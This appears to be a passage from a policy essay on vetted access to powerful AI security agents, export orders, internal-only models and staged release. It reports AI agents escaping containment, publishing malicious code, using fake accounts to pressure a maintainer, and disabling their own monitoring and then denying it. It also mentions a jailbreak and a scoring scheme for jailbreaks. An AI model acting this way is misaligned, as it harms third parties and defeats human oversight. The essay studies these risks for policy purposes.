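They were writing about competition in general, but vetting gives the same companies another kind of control. Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2. It also decides whether other security companies may build products on Mythos, and it does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. There may be good safety reasons for this rule, and nothing suggests that Anthropic has used it to hurt a competitor. But Anthropic judges applications from firms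 that may compete with it, and the only remedy it describes for a rejected firm is to reapply after seven days.

Open-weight models would limit this power, but only by giving up the control that vetting provides. A less drastic remedy would keep the checks but take some decisions away from the seller. Companies could publish how many applicants they reject, by country and organization size, and an outside body could hear appeals, neither of which would make attacks easier.

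### When the US government chose the users

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US Commerce Department overrode Anthropic's choices about who could have access to the models with an order against giving it to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered even Anthropic staff who were not US citizens.

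The cause was a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the demonstration code. If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

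The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew the order's controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that exporting them no longer required a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

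Nationality is a poor test of whether someone should have a powerful agent. The order shut out a foreign hospital that Anthropic had vetted, while its terms would have let in an American criminal. Approved users' access also proved fragile. A security team that had built its work around Mythos lost it overnight through no fault of its own. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. If they build one, the next order could be narrower, but governments might also be quicker to issue it.

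Washington has used vetting as a lighter measure too. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Are restricted agents safe?

Vetting is meant to screen out bad users. Relying on it means assuming that a good user's agent will do what the user wants, and the incidents of 2026 make that hard to believe.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were working for OpenAI's own staff, and so was the agent that escaped during training in September. By early September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5, then available only to selected partners, put a malicious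 package in a public software registry. Anthropic concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real.

The UK AI Security Institute, about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could find, had similar trouble when it tested Mythos 5 in July with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted. The maintainer was in much the same position as Shambaugh, except that the operator was a public body with a good reason for running the agent.

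These cases came from tests meant to bring out dangerous abilities, so such behavior would be less common in an approved company's normal work. But the programme is designed to give approved users weaker safeguards than the public has, so a misbehaving agent is less restricted in their hands. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes an attempt to address this by training the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. Outside testers would need to confirm that this training still works in long tasks.

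Restricting access did help in other ways. Accidents are rarer when fewer people run an agent. OpenAI was also able to stop its own agent in September, and victims could find out whom to contact. But a vetted organisation still needs a sandbox with no route to the internet, and someone watching it.

The monitoring also has to be independent of the agent. In October, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that two of OpenAI's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them, and that one of the agents then denied it.

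### Models that stay inside the company

If approved customers can't fully control an agent, a company might decide to keep it internal. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that staff at both companies were debating this, and that many no longer believed their employer's strongest models could be released safely. The models were far ahead of the public ones and had been hard to contain in internal tests. Some employees thought the problems could be solved, and others wanted training to stop.

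Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but most of the serious incidents described above happened before any customer was involved. Anthropic made the same point in its response to Axios, and added that it might slow down or hold back. An internal model can still write the company's code, run experiments and help build the next model, with access to valuable systems.

In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models. Rules that begin when a company releases a model would miss these uses. They could also encourage secrecy, because a company that found the release requirements too strict could avoid them by keeping the model for its own use.

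Anthropic has promised the US government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test them before a broad release. This is useful, but the promise is tied to release, so officials might not get timely access to a model that never reaches the public. It would be better to start outside testing when a company begins using a model for its own important work.

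Keeping models internal would also concentrate power more than giving them to vetted users does. A few hundred organisations know what Mythos can do, and some of them can contradict Anthropic's account of it. If a company kept its best agents to itself, it could use them to compete with everyone else, while the public would learn about them only through leaks and voluntary reports.

### Recall or graded release

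Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, called in October 2026 for a recall of open-ended agents, which people can set to almost any task. A recall is technically easy for agents that depend on a closed model, as Anthropic's shutdown in June showed, but it would not reach a copy of OpenClaw connected to Kimi's downloaded weights. A recall limited to companies that can comply would therefore remove the agents that found the flaws in Firefox, while attackers kept theirs. A narrower recall may work best, such as withdrawing a particular model from unsupervised work after a serious incident until its developer finds the cause.

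Others propose releasing agents in stages. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show it is safe, rather than choose between open and closed. Testing institutes would set common thresholds by checking what a model can do in specific threat scenarios. The report was about open-weight models, but developers could use the same approach to move a model from internal tests to outside testers, then to vetted defenders, then to the public with safeguards, and finally, if the evidence allowed, to open weights.

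The weakness of this plan is that every serious developer has to follow it. The think tank gives the example of Anthropic warning that Claude Opus 4 might help people make dangerous weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general tests. Without a shared standard, one company's caution delays the risk by a few months and gives its competitor an advantage. The delay is useful, so the stages are still worth keeping, but companies should plan for what happens when it ends.

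Developers would also need a way to compare dangers. Anthropic has drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards. It scores each jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first criterion, which might have given the government grounds for a milder response. The same four criteria could help a developer decide whether to publish a harness, because they distinguish a general assistant from a ready-made attack kit.

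Companies still have to decide when to move a model to the next stage. Google's twelve days look arbitrary, and Anthropic opened Fable, a version of Mythos, to the public 18 days after a count showed that only 6% of the flaws it had found in open-source software were patched. Fable's safeguards made that much less risky than it sounds. But if early access is meant to let defenders repair flaws first, the share of serious flaws they have repaired is a better guide than the number of days elapsed, and companies could publish that share before each wider release.
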